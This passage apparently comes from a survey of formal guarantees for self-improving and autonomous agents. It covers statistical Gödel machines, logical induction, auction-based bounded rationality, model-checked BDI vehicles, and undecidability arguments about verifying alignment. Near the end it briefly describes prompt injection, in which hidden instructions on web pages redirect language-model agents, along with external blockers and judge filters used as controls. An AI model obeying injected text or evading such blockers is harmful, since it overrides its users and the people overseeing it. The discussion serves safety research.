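*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) restored a guarantee, though a weaker one than Schmidhuber's. The system compares each proposed version with the current one on fresh test examples, and adopts it only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough. Statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of error in each test. If forty useless changes each had a 5% chance of passing and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 87%.

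The statistical Gödel machine therefore has a lifetime error budget, δ, which it divides among its tests. For example, it can allow test number k an error probability of δ/(k(k + 1)). With δ = 0.05, this is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. The total never exceeds 5%, however many changes the system considers. So with probability at least 95%, it never adopts a change that isn't an improvement, and its expected score on the chosen measure never falls.

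Stricter tests need more evidence. Under the simplest test that Wu and colleagues analyse, a change that improves the score by two percentage points has a 90% chance of being accepted with about 59,000 examples on the first test and about 92,000 on the tenth.

In one experiment, a program repeatedly adjusted the settings of a numerical method. When it adopted every change that looked good on eight examples, it made at least one change that was no improvement in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The statistical Gödel machine never did, and its final versions solved slightly more tasks on average (77.7%, compared with 75.8%), but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test for each change also made no errors and needed fewer evaluations than the statistical Gödel machine. In simulations with other kinds of changes, the lifetime budget cut the share of runs with an error from 3–4%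 to at most 0.2%. But nearly all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect, and it also rejected more of the useful changes, so the final scores were lower than with ordinary tests.

Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier. The system adopted a change that raised accuracy by about 12 points, then rejected a second that had looked slightly better in development but showed no gain on fresh images. This shows that the procedure runs, but two decisions are too few to estimate how often it errs.

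The guarantee covers only the average score on a fixed measure. It doesn't limit how bad a rare failure can be, and it doesn't show that a change is better for the machine's whole future, as Schmidhuber's criterion requires. The machine can't rewrite the code that runs the tests and tracks the error budget, so it never has to show that a changed version of that code is reliable. If the machine's changes alter the kind of tasks it faces, the guarantee needs a new justification. SEA, a system that Biswa Sengupta released in July 2026, builds on this method, and its safety under such shifts is also unproved.

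The lifetime budget can also stop improvement. Wu and colleagues proved that if the evidence from a single test has a fixed maximum strength, the expected number of changes the machine ever adopts is finite. The permitted error probability keeps shrinking until no test of that strength can meet it. To keep improving, the machine would need ever stronger evidence or a separate justification for a larger budget.

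## Logical inductors and agents that bet on unproved statements

The Gödel machine rewrites itself only when it has a proof, but most agents have to act before they have one. A chess program, for example, rarely has a proof that its next move is the best, so it needs to estimate how likely that is. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for assigning probabilities to unproved statements, and an algorithm that meets it. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) later proposed a similar standard for choosing actions. A computer can meet both standards, but neither guarantees that the agent will perform well by any particular time.

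### A distant digit of pi

Suppose an agent can choose between 0.6 points and a number of points equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. No known method could compute that digit in a practical amount of time. About half of the known binary digits are 1s, so the second option seems to be worth 0.5 points, and the agent should take the 0.6 points.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't support this reasoning. It gives every theorem probability 1, and the digit's value can be proved in arithmetic. The probability that the digit is 1 must therefore be either 0 or 1, and an agent that assigns it 1/2 violates the theory. As Oesterheld and colleagues point out, standard decision theory can only recommend computing the digit.

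The rules of probability were designed for *empirical* uncertainty, which an agent can remove only by observing something, such as whether a hidden coin shows heads. Uncertainty about π is *logical*, meaning the agent could remove it just by thinking for longer.

The usual argument for the rules is that an agent that breaks them is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. With logical facts, however, a bookmaker can guarantee a loss just by knowing something the agent hasn't worked out. Anyone who has computed the digit can take money from an agent that bets on it at even odds, but this doesn't show that the agent was unreasonable. Garrabrant and colleagues kept the betting argument and limited the bookmaker's computing power.

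Programs like FairBot look for proofs about their opponents. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes logical induction as a way for such a program to have a degree of confidence in its opponent and to revise that confidence while it searches for a proof.

### A market in mathematical statements

In a hypothetical market, every sentence of arithmetic has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. A slow *deductive process* publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters.

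A *trader* is a program that produces a trading strategy each day, stating how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell at any prices. It must produce the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The number of shares must vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't cause a sudden switch from buying to selling.

Garrabrant and colleagues judge a trader by the total value of its cash and shares in every *plausible world*, which is a way of marking all sentences true or false that fits the theorems listed so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader *exploits* the market if this value, over all days and all plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed level but can rise without limit. A market is a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

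For example, suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, and a trader buys one every day. Once the deductive process lists the sentence, every share is certain to pay $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever and exploits the market. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved or refuted. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but can't prove or refute either A or B. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5. Once the deductive process lists "A or B", they are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, because at least one of A and B is true there.

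A trader that makes a million dollars and then stops doesn't exploit the market, because its gains have a limit. The criterion therefore allows any finite amount of bad pricing.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

Some sentences refer to their own price, such as "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". At 40 cents the sentence is true and a share pays $1, while at 60 cents it is false and a share pays nothing. A trader that bought whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold otherwise would profit at any price. Logical induction excludes this trader by requiring the amount traded to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys ten shares at 40 cents and sells ten at 60 must then trade nothing at some price in between, and the market price can be set there.

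Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm uses this idea for all traders at once. On day n, it works as follows:

1. Take the first n traders from a list of all polynomial-time traders.
2. Make copies of each trader with loss limits of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scale down any trade that could take a copy past its limit in some plausible world.
3. Add all the trades together, with weights that shrink so fast that the combined losses can never exceed a fixed amount. The result is a single large trader.
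4. Search for prices at which this large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars that day in any world.

A fixed-point argument shows that such prices exist. It uses a rule that raises the price of every sentence the large trader would buy and lowers the price of every sentence it would sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. The trader's strategy is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem the rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost $0, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm only needs to approximate these prices.

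The large trader gains at most $1 over all days. If an ordinary trader exploited the market, its copy with a high enough loss limit would gain without bound, and the other copies couldn't lose enough to cancel this out. The large trader would then also gain without bound, which contradicts the $1 limit.

This takes time at least exponential in the number of sentences that the traders mention. The search tries one list of prices after another, and for 100 sentences priced in whole cents there are about 10²⁰⁰ lists. Enforcing the loss limits means checking up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways of marking those sentences true or false.

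A faster algorithm may exist, but none can set the prices in polynomial time. If one did, a trader could run the same algorithm to compute in advance the price of "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". The continuity rule allows fixed orders, so the trader could then place one to buy or sell and make at least 50 cents each time.

### What the prices learn

Most proofs about logical inductors show that if the prices lacked some desirable property, a polynomial-time trader could exploit them. For example, every price converges, because if the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high, making 20 cents each time without ever risking more than 40 cents. The limiting prices also obey the ordinary laws of probability. The prices of theorems approach $1, those of refutable sentences approach $0, and those of sentences that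 arithmetic can't settle approach values strictly in between.

Prices can also become accurate long before proofs are available. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be theorems that a program can write down in polynomial time, however long their proofs are. Then the price of φₙ on day n approaches $1 as n grows. For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that it does. Let φₙ be the statement that its output on input n is 0, 1 or 2. Running the program on input n might take far more than n days, yet the price of φₙ is near $1 by day n, once n is large enough. If it weren't, a trader could buy φₙ cheaply, wait for the proof, and repeat. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy began to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of the others.

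When traders can find no pattern in a set of statements, the market's prices approach the frequency with which the statements are true. Suppose each statement concerns a digit of π too distant to compute in time, and no polynomial-time method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a group of these digits with an unusual share of 7s. The price of "this digit is a 7" then approaches 10 cents. For binary digits, the price approaches 50 cents, which is the estimate needed by the agent with the 0.6-point offer.

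Logical inductors are *calibrated* in the following sense. Let each φₙ be a statement that arithmetic can prove or disprove. If there are infinitely many days n on which φₙ is priced between 79 and 81 cents, and the share of these φₙ that are true converges, its limit is from 79% to 81%.

However, the share may not converge. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and each block is entirely true or entirely false depending on its own unpredictable digit. No efficient method can then improve on a price of 50 cents. But if the tenth block is true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true when it ends, and if the eleventh is false, at least 90% are false when that one ends, so the prices will look badly biased on most days. The average error does tend to zero on a series of predictions if a polynomial-time program can always find out how the earlier ones turned out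 before the next is due.

A logical inductor also has accurate beliefs about its own prices. If today's price of a sentence is comfortably between 40 and 60 cents, the sentence stating that it is in this range has a price near $1. If today's price is well outside the range, that second sentence has a price near zero. The price of the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" approaches 50 cents. It is always very slightly above or below that, and traders can't predict which.

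The market's current prices also express trust in its later ones. Roughly, conditional on a sentence's future price being above 70 cents, its probability today is at least 70%. Löb's theorem prevents a theory from proving that all its own proofs can be trusted, but it doesn't rule out this weaker, probabilistic trust. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function f, the day-n price of "Peano arithmetic has no contradiction with a proof of at most f(n) characters" approaches $1 as n grows. But the price of the statement that arithmetic is consistent stays below $1 in the limit, because arithmetic can't prove it.

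The limiting prices can also predict observations. They assign every string of bits a probability of at least some fixed fraction of what Solomonoff's prior, the basis of AIXI's beliefs, assigns it.

### Why there is no deadline

None of these theorems guarantees anything about a particular day. If someone sets every price to zero on day 23, the market is still a logical inductor, because a trader cannot make unlimited gains in a single day. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical.

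Even for one well-behaved algorithm, no computable bound on the rate of convergence covers every sentence. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence, a day from which the sentence's price stays within 10 cents of its limit. We could then write another program that calculates this day for the sentence "this program outputs 1" and computes the price on that day. If the price is above 50 cents, the program outputs 0, and otherwise it outputs 1. An output of 0 makes the sentence refutable, so its limiting price is 0 and the price that day should have been at most 10 cents, but it was above 50. An output of 1 leads to a similar contradiction.

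*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes the related criticism that the theory gives no usable estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. The theory also puts no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do.

Researchers can check coherence at a single moment if they consider only a small set of events. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked language models for the probabilities of events based on stock returns and calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee against the answers. This calculation doesn't require knowing which events happened. They found substantial incoherence, which increased when the events had more complex logical relationships. Irrelevant details in the question could increase the incoherence tenfold.

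*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) goes further and trains language models against bettors with limited computing power. *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (2025) gives an efficient counterpart to Solomonoff's method for predicting sequences. Under an assumption from complexity theory, this counterpart works for all sequences that efficient randomised programs generate. None of these is a faster logical inductor, because they don't price every sentence of arithmetic.

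### Beliefs about actions the agent never takes

An obvious way to build an agent from a logical inductor fails, as Garrabrant pointed out in 2017 and Oesterheld and colleagues later explained. In this design, the market estimates the reward of each action, given that the agent takes it, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose that every day an agent can take either 5 points or 10, and the market prices imply that taking the 10 would bring nothing, so the agent takes the 5. A trader who knows better can bet that the agent would get 10 points if it took the 10, but the agent never does, so the market cancels the bet. The prices of "the agent takes the 10" and "the agent takes the 10 and gets 10 points" both approach zero. The estimate of what the 10 would bring depends on the ratio between these prices, which can stay wrong forever without any trader being able to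 profit from the error. AIXI with a dogmatic prior gets stuck in a similar way, because it never tests whether the punishment it expects would happen.

Forcing the agent to explore at random would settle some of the bets, but if it took the worse action on 1% of days, it would lose an average of 0.05 points per day indefinitely. Oesterheld and colleagues also don't want a standard of rationality to depend on randomness that the environment can't predict, because an agent may not have access to such randomness.

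### An auction for every decision

In their theory, the agent faces a new set of options in each round, picks one, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It must also estimate that reward. A *hypothesis* is a rival program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for it. The theory never uses the rewards of options that the agent didn't take.

A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two requirements:

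- No overestimation: the average of its estimates minus its rewards is at most zero in the limit.
- Coverage: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations. The sum of the rewards minus the promises in those tests must go to minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

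Without the coverage requirement, an agent could act badly and give low estimates. Without the requirement not to overestimate, it could always give an estimate of 1, so that no hypothesis promised more. An agent that meets both requirements either gets the rewards that the hypotheses promise or has evidence that following them doesn't produce those rewards.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in every round:

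1. Each hypothesis has an account and receives a small allowance.
2. It bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if it can't afford that much.
3. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its own estimate.
4. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

The allowances per round shrink towards zero on average, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited total over time. Because no balance falls below zero, the winners' losses can't exceed the total allowances, so the average overestimate tends to zero. If the agent keeps rejecting a hypothesis that promises more, that hypothesis's balance must be too low to cover its promise, which means it lost its growing allowance on tests that went badly.

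Suppose that in round t the agent can bet on the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π or take a sure payment, which alternates between 0.3 and 0.7. Three of the hypotheses are:

- Bet on the digit and promise 0.9. This one loses an average of 0.4 each time it wins the auction at that price, and soon can't afford to bid so high.
- Bet on the digit and promise 0.49. This one gains an average of 0.01 each time it wins, so it can keep bidding.
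- Take the sure payment and promise exactly that amount. This one always breaks even.

The agent learns to bet on the digit when the sure payment is 0.3 and to take the payment when it is 0.7, which earns an average of 0.6 points per round. The hypothesis that promises 0.9 keeps receiving its allowance and sometimes wins again, but the share of rounds it wins shrinks toward zero. The example assumes that the agent can't predict the digits and that the timing of its tests is unrelated to them.

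In general, suppose that in every round t some option guarantees a reward of at least Lₜ, and an efficient program can identify both the option and Lₜ. Then the agent's average reward in the limit is at least the average of Lₜ. The same holds for options with random rewards, with the average expected reward in place of the guaranteed one. The rewards need only look random to programs with the agent's computing power.

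To cover every hypothesis that runs in time proportional to g(t), the auction needs time proportional to g(t) × q(t), where q can grow as slowly as the designer likes. The extra factor is necessary. If the agent ran within g(t), one of the hypotheses could run the agent's program, recommend a different option, and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it.

### Offers that depend on the agent's choice

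Regret isn't always a sensible measure when the environment can predict the agent. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which one option pays 0.5 and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the 0.5, and nothing otherwise. Whichever option a predictable agent chooses, the other would have paid 0.5 more, so its regret grows by 0.5 in every round. A boundedly rational inductive agent comes to take the 0.5 in nearly every round, because that option always pays at least as much as the hypothesis recommending it predicts.

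An agent that can randomise independently of the environment can make its regret per round tend to zero, but this can be the wrong aim. Suppose an agent chooses option A with probability p and option B otherwise. A gives a reward of 0.25 + p/2, and B gives p/4 more than A. An agent that always chooses A gets 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, because B would have given 1. An agent that always chooses B has no regret but gets only 0.25.

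Two such agents can also learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each aims only for reward in the current round. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting), each agent is guaranteed only an average reward of at least 1 in the limit, and almost any combination of strategies that gives both players more than 1 is possible. To construct cooperating agents, Oesterheld and colleagues let each player test the hypothesis "defect, and get 4" only in rounds when the other player also defects. The hypothesis fails these tests because the player earns 1, although it would have done well in the other rounds. The coverage requirement allows this selective testing, so the theory doesn't determine whether two agents will cooperate.

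### The cost of testing

The standard allows an agent to behave arbitrarily for its first billion rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues reply that no theory could specify the best use of ten hours of computing time on any given problem, so they settle for learning in the limit. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality applies from the first decision, but finding a bounded-optimal program is usually too hard. By contrast, a designer can build the auction for any set of hypotheses that a program can list.

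The proof for the auction also implies some finite bounds. Suppose one option always pays 0.6, and the tenth hypothesis on the list recommends it and promises 0.6. Once the hypothesis's balance reaches 0.6, it can bid the full 0.6 in every later round without losing money, so the agent's estimate never falls below 0.6 again.

How long this takes depends on the allowance. Oesterheld and colleagues' example gives hypothesis i an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n, and these allowances could take about 6 × 10²⁵ rounds to add up to 0.6. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) also meets their conditions and takes only about 940 rounds. The agent's average reward is then at least 0.51 after 10,000 rounds and 0.596 after a million. But if the useful hypothesis is the thousandth on the list, it may need about 90 billion rounds before it can bid in full.

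A larger allowance also permits more failed tests. Over a million rounds, the agent's total rewards can fall short of its estimates by at most about 24 points with the smaller allowance and about 3,300 with the larger one. Both shortfalls become negligible when averaged over the rounds, which is the main reply to the objection that exploration sacrifices too much reward.

This reply doesn't help if a single test does permanent harm. Suppose a hypothesis promises a reward of 1 for opening a door that turns out to be a trap. Its allowance grows until it wins an auction, and the agent opens the door. From then on every reward is zero and the estimates fall towards zero, so the agent still meets both requirements. The theorem about guaranteed rewards still holds too, because no option guarantees a reward above zero any more.

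The agent is deliberately short-sighted: it is designed to pursue only the reward for the present decision. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a more complex auction, in which hypotheses bid on combinations of decisions, could account for later consequences, but the agent would still have to test hypotheses that overestimate rewards. A designer can also leave out dangerous hypotheses, because the theory works for any set of them. That requires knowing in advance which actions are dangerous, or having an adviser who does, as in Kosoy's approach.

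## Autonomous vehicles whose decisions were model-checked

A designer who knows in advance which actions are dangerous can write an agent's program by hand and then prove that it never chooses them. Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis, Matt Webster and their colleagues have done this for simulated or experimental satellites, aircraft, cars and vehicle convoys. These agents don't learn, and nobody has proved that their choices are the best possible. The proof shows that, from the first action, the agent's choices meet a specification given the information it has. It doesn't cover what happens after the agent chooses.

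### Programs made of beliefs, goals and plans

A *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agent keeps three kinds of records. Its beliefs are statements about the world, such as "the road ahead is clear", and may be false. Its desires, which programmers usually call goals, are statements it should make true. Its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, stress that these words are metaphors and that the program has no beliefs in the human sense. Keeping these records lets anyone look up the agent's reasons for a choice.

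The group writes its agents in a language called Gwendolen. Each plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) gives an example in which the trigger is the goal of eating, and the condition is that the agent believes it has money but no food. The steps are to go to the shop, buy food, go home, eat, and record the belief that it has eaten.

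The BDI program gives instructions to conventional controllers. In an unmanned aircraft, for example, the program chooses the destination and the autopilot flies there. A layer between them turns measurements into beliefs, so the program receives "this thruster is broken" instead of a series of fuel pressures. Fisher, Dennis and Webster recommend testing the hardware, analysing the controllers mathematically and in simulation, and using formal proof for the decision program. Formal proof is feasible for the decision program because it works with a limited number of yes-or-no beliefs.

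### Visiting every state

*Model checking* explores every state a system can reach to check whether its behaviour satisfies a formula, called the specification. Here a state includes all the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. The checker starts from the initial state, tries every possible input, records each new state and repeats the process from there until it finds no new states. If a run violates the specification, the checker returns that run as a counterexample.

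The formulas belong to *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. □p means that p is true at every step from now on, and ◇p that it is true at some step. The group's checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), also has operators for the agent's records and actions. B p means that the agent believes p, I p that it intends to make p true, and A p that its latest action was p. A requirement for a rescue robot might be

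B found → ◇(B free ∨ I free)

In words, if the robot believes it has found a trapped person, it eventually either believes the person is free or intends to free them.

Many model checkers examine a simplified model of a program, which may differ from the real code. AJPF runs the code itself on a modified Java virtual machine that can return to an earlier point and try a different input.

The checker also needs a stand-in for the outside world. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) list the beliefs that sensors and messages could give the agent. Each time the agent acts, the checker tries every combination. Because no physics is involved, they prove that the agent always *believes* that nothing bad is happening, rather than that nothing bad ever happens. In their words, "any guarantees here are about the autonomous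 system's decisions, not about its external effects".

### A car that accelerates only when it believes it is safe

One of their agents is a cruise control that tries to reach the speed limit. It can receive four beliefs: that the gap to the car in front is safe, that the car is at the speed limit, that the driver is accelerating, and that the driver is braking. Dennis and colleagues proved

□(A accelerate → B safe)

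or "whenever the car accelerates, it believes that the gap is safe". An accident is still possible if something fails outside the decision program:

- The sensor may report a gap of 50 metres when the real one is 20.
- The gap may be right but the calculation of what counts as safe wrong.
- The calculation may assume dry-road braking when the road is icy.
- The program may order the car to brake and the brakes fail.

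The property is true in all four cases. It excludes only accidents in which the program accelerates without believing that the gap is safe. It doesn't require the car to brake when the gap becomes unsafe. The program contains a plan for braking then, but proving that the plan works as intended requires another formula.

An error in the paper's formula for a safe gap illustrates the second kind of failure. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². The rear car can accelerate at 2 m/s² and takes one second to react. In the worst case, the front car brakes just as the rear car starts to accelerate. The rear car then needs 133.4 metres to stop and the front car 90, so the gap must be more than 43.4 metres. The printed formula gives 13.4 metres because it leaves out the distance the rear car covers at its existing speed during the reaction time. This is probably a misprint.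 But if the software had contained the same mistake, the model checker would still have confirmed the property, because it does not check how the belief "safe" arises.

Dennis and colleagues can extend a proof to outcomes by adding explicit assumptions. They checked that a search robot on a grid of nine squares eventually believes it has visited every square, unless it believes it has seen a human. They then assumed that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the human stays still, and a theorem prover derived that the robot actually finds the human. If the human can move, the proof fails. With this approach, a reader can see each assumption about the world without having to look for it inside a simulation.

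### Satellites, aircraft and convoys

The satellite program was already running in simulations and on a test rig when Dennis and colleagues began to verify it. Each satellite has to take up a position in a formation. It has three thrusters with two fuel lines each, so it can switch lines if one breaks. The checks ran on a laptop:

| Thrusters that can fail | Property checked | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
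| None | The satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One | The same, if switching fuel lines works | 2,890 | 7 minutes 19 seconds |
| Three | It eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 hour 18 minutes 42 seconds |

All three results assume that the satellite receives a route when it requests one and that following the route brings it to its position. The property checked for three thrusters is weaker because the stronger property's formula made the check too large.

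The analysis found mistakes that testing had missed. For example, the program had no plan for what to do if a thruster was reported broken after the satellite had abandoned the manoeuvre. The programmers added plans for such cases.

Webster and colleagues applied the method to a simulated unmanned aircraft. A regulator can certify most of its parts under existing rules, but needs new evidence for the functions that those rules leave to a pilot on board. The researchers checked 23 properties based on the Rules of the Air and on good airmanship, and took 15 airmanship requirements from interviews with experts. One requirement was false for a version of the program, so they traced and corrected the error and ran the check again.

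Most of these properties concern beliefs and actions, but one requires the aircraft to stay at least 500 feet from any other. Checking it meant adding distance and time to the model of the surroundings, so the result also depends on that model. The 500-foot minimum is an interpretation of the rules. It comes from a rule about low flying, while the general rule only forbids flying close enough to create a danger of collision.

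In a vehicle platoon, a professional driver leads and the other vehicles follow automatically at short distances. To join, a vehicle sends the leader a request. The leader has another vehicle open a gap and then sends an agreement. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) proved that a vehicle never starts to change lanes to join unless it believes the leader has agreed. Checking properties of a single vehicle's program took about 12 hours. The paper doesn't report the number of states.

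AJPF was too slow for a whole platoon and couldn't handle deadlines, so Kamali and colleagues built a simpler model of a leader and three followers, with clocks but without beliefs. Another tool, Uppaal, checked it in under three seconds. In this model, joining always takes between 50 and 90 seconds. They proved that results from the two tools can be combined, provided the simple model matches the vehicles' code. But they wrote that model by hand, and supported the match by checking some formulas that describe the model's behaviour against the code.

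The agreement property does not rule out an accident here either. A human driver carries out the lane change, and if the driver takes too long, the leader orders the gap to close. A vehicle that still believed it had the agreement could then move into the closing gap without violating the property. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) later added reasoning about space. A vehicle first claims a stretch of the next lane, and turns the claim into a reservation only if it decides that changing lanes is safe.

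### Too many combinations

With n yes-or-no beliefs, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations each time the agent acts. The single-lane cruise control has four incoming beliefs and so 16 combinations. A version that also changes lanes has seven, which gives 128 combinations per action and about 10²¹ different histories after ten actions. The checker explores each state only once, however many histories lead to it, but the number of states can still double with each added belief, a problem known as *state explosion*.

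AJPF is especially slow because it runs real code through several layers of software, and this affected the platoon's design. Kamali and colleagues wanted the vehicles to keep the platoon safe when messages were briefly delayed and to dissolve it when the delay was too long. AJPF could no longer verify any property with these two procedures added, so the team left both out of the verified program, which made it less able to cope with a radio fault.

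Replacing the world with combinations of beliefs makes checking feasible, but it includes situations that may never occur. The cruise control, for instance, had to behave correctly when the driver was braking and accelerating at once. A property that holds for every combination also holds for the realistic ones, but if it fails only for an impossible combination, the checker reports an error that could never happen on the road. Someone therefore has to judge whether each reported error could happen, which isn't always obvious. Dennis and colleagues note that a faulty sensor could report both pedals pressed.

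The checker can also miss inputs that do occur, which is more dangerous than the opposite mistake. Dennis and colleagues chose the list of inputs by hand. For the satellites, they excluded corrupted messages and messages from unknown agents. They also assumed that reasoning is instantaneous and that beliefs from outside change only when the agent acts, but a real sensor reading can change while the program is still choosing. They describe their model of the world as extremely conservative, which is fair for the combinations of inputs it includes but not for its assumptions about timing.

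### Where responsibility lies

These proofs cover only the small symbolic program at the top, while many accidents begin in the sensors, the controllers or the world. Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend this focus because the program makes the choices for which people would hold a human responsible. We consider a person's behaviour safe if they competently make the safest decision they can, based on the information they have. A proof of this kind distinguishes an agent that causes harm because its beliefs are wrong from one that knows about the danger and goes ahead. Fisher, Dennis and Webster consider the second case worse and think that excluding it is the most important part of verification.

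This reply is convincing for certification, where the program replaces a pilot and engineers already have accepted methods for the rest of the aircraft. It is weaker as an account of responsibility. A driver who never looks in the mirror doesn't knowingly pull out in front of anyone, but we still blame him. The cruise-control property doesn't require the agent to keep its beliefs accurate. A designer could add rules, such as never changing lanes without first checking the sensors, but the proof would still depend on what the sensors detect. If a trained neural network interprets the camera images, the network needs its own guarantee.

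MIRI suggested in 2013 that the first AI systems with general, human-level abilities might have a similar structure, with only the top layer designed for formal proof. That would help only if the top layer made the important decisions. If a trained network below it proposed the options and described their consequences, misleading descriptions could lead even a verified top layer to choose a bad option.

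### Agents that write their own plans

The Gwendolen programmer writes every plan before the agent starts, so a checker can examine them all. But an agent built around a language model composes its plans while it runs. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Ian Foster argues that such an agent has no finished policy to verify in advance, only a *policy generator*. Proving that the agent stays within a set of safe states would require showing that no policy the generator might produce ever leaves the set. Foster expects this to be intractable, or possible only in a trivial sense.

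A checker also has no short list of possible inputs to try when the agent is a language model. A message to a satellite can only add one of a few known beliefs, and the programmer has decided what each one does. But a language model processes a web page in the same way as its user's instructions, so text on the page may change the agent's goals. Attackers exploit this in *prompt injection*, hiding instructions in material the agent reads.

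Foster proposes enforcing the most important rules outside the generator, with a small trusted mechanism that blocks forbidden actions. For example, a payment system could refuse any transfer above $100 without a person's approval, whatever the agent requests. A designer then has to verify only the payment system. As in the work on vehicles, the proof covers a small part of a large system, but here that part only blocks actions and doesn't choose them. Fisher, Dennis and Webster's reply about responsibility therefore doesn't apply, because the proof shows that certain actions can't happen but not why the agent chose the permitted ones.

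Foster would judge an agent's choices by Simon's satisficing standard, relative to the information, time and resources the agent had. An agent could then act correctly and still fail to reach its goal. Fisher, Dennis and Webster apply a similar standard to humans, but Foster's also accounts for limits on time and computation. Their checks ignore those limits by treating reasoning as instantaneous. Foster presents the standard as a direction for research and doesn't give a formal model.

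Applying this standard requires knowing what information the agent had. In a BDI program, an investigator can read the list of beliefs the agent held when it made the choice. Foster notes that a language-model agent's information may be spread across stored notes, retrieved documents, summaries and the model's parameters. Investigators also cannot yet reliably identify which decision caused a failure when several such agents work together.

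Some designers therefore keep the older kind of program for important decisions. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) uses a BDI agent because its decisions can be verified, and gives Gwendolen and AJPF as an example. The checking happens before deployment, so it doesn't slow the robot down. The paper also suggests translating the verified formulas into ordinary language, so people without training in logic can judge whether the formulas express what the robot is supposed to do.

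## Proofs about trained neural networks

A Gwendolen program lists its goals and plans in its code, where a checker can find them. A trained neural network consists of numbers, called *weights*, that a training algorithm has adjusted until the network's outputs are acceptable. A checker can't read a goal from any single weight, so proofs about a network usually concern which outputs it gives for which inputs.

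### The limit for programs in general

By *Rice's theorem*, from 1953, no procedure can decide for every program whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. For example, no procedure can take any program for flying an aircraft and decide whether it ever outputs the order "dive".

The proof uses the halting problem. For any program X, we can write a new program that ignores its input, runs X, and outputs "dive" if and only if X halts. A procedure that could answer the inspector's question for every program would then solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

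The theorem is about a single procedure that must be right about every program. It allows proofs about particular programs. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that always outputs "climb" never outputs "dive". The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know".

Several papers have still drawn strong conclusions from it. Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no procedure can decide whether an AI system would harm people, and others have made similar arguments about controlling and monitoring AI. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses the theorems of Rice and Gödel to argue that nobody can verify whether a generally capable AI system is *aligned*, meaning that it does what its designers intend.

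In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept the theorem but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They assume the designers have already written a *judge*, a program that decides whether a given output is acceptable for a given input. Even then, no procedure can decide, for every AI system, whether the judge would accept all its outputs. They therefore propose building systems only from parts with a proven property, combined by operations that preserve it. The property in their example is halting. A network with finitely many layers always halts because each layer does a fixed amount of computation.

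Few properties carry over so easily when programs are combined. If two programs each turn an aircraft by at most 3 degrees, running one after the other can turn it by 6. For alignment itself, Melo and colleagues suggest a filter that runs the judge on each output and substitutes a harmless one if the judge rejects it. Every output is then acceptable by construction, though the system may do nothing useful. A judge that checks outputs one at a time can also miss harm done by a series of them. Melo and colleagues recognise that writing the judge is the main practical difficulty.

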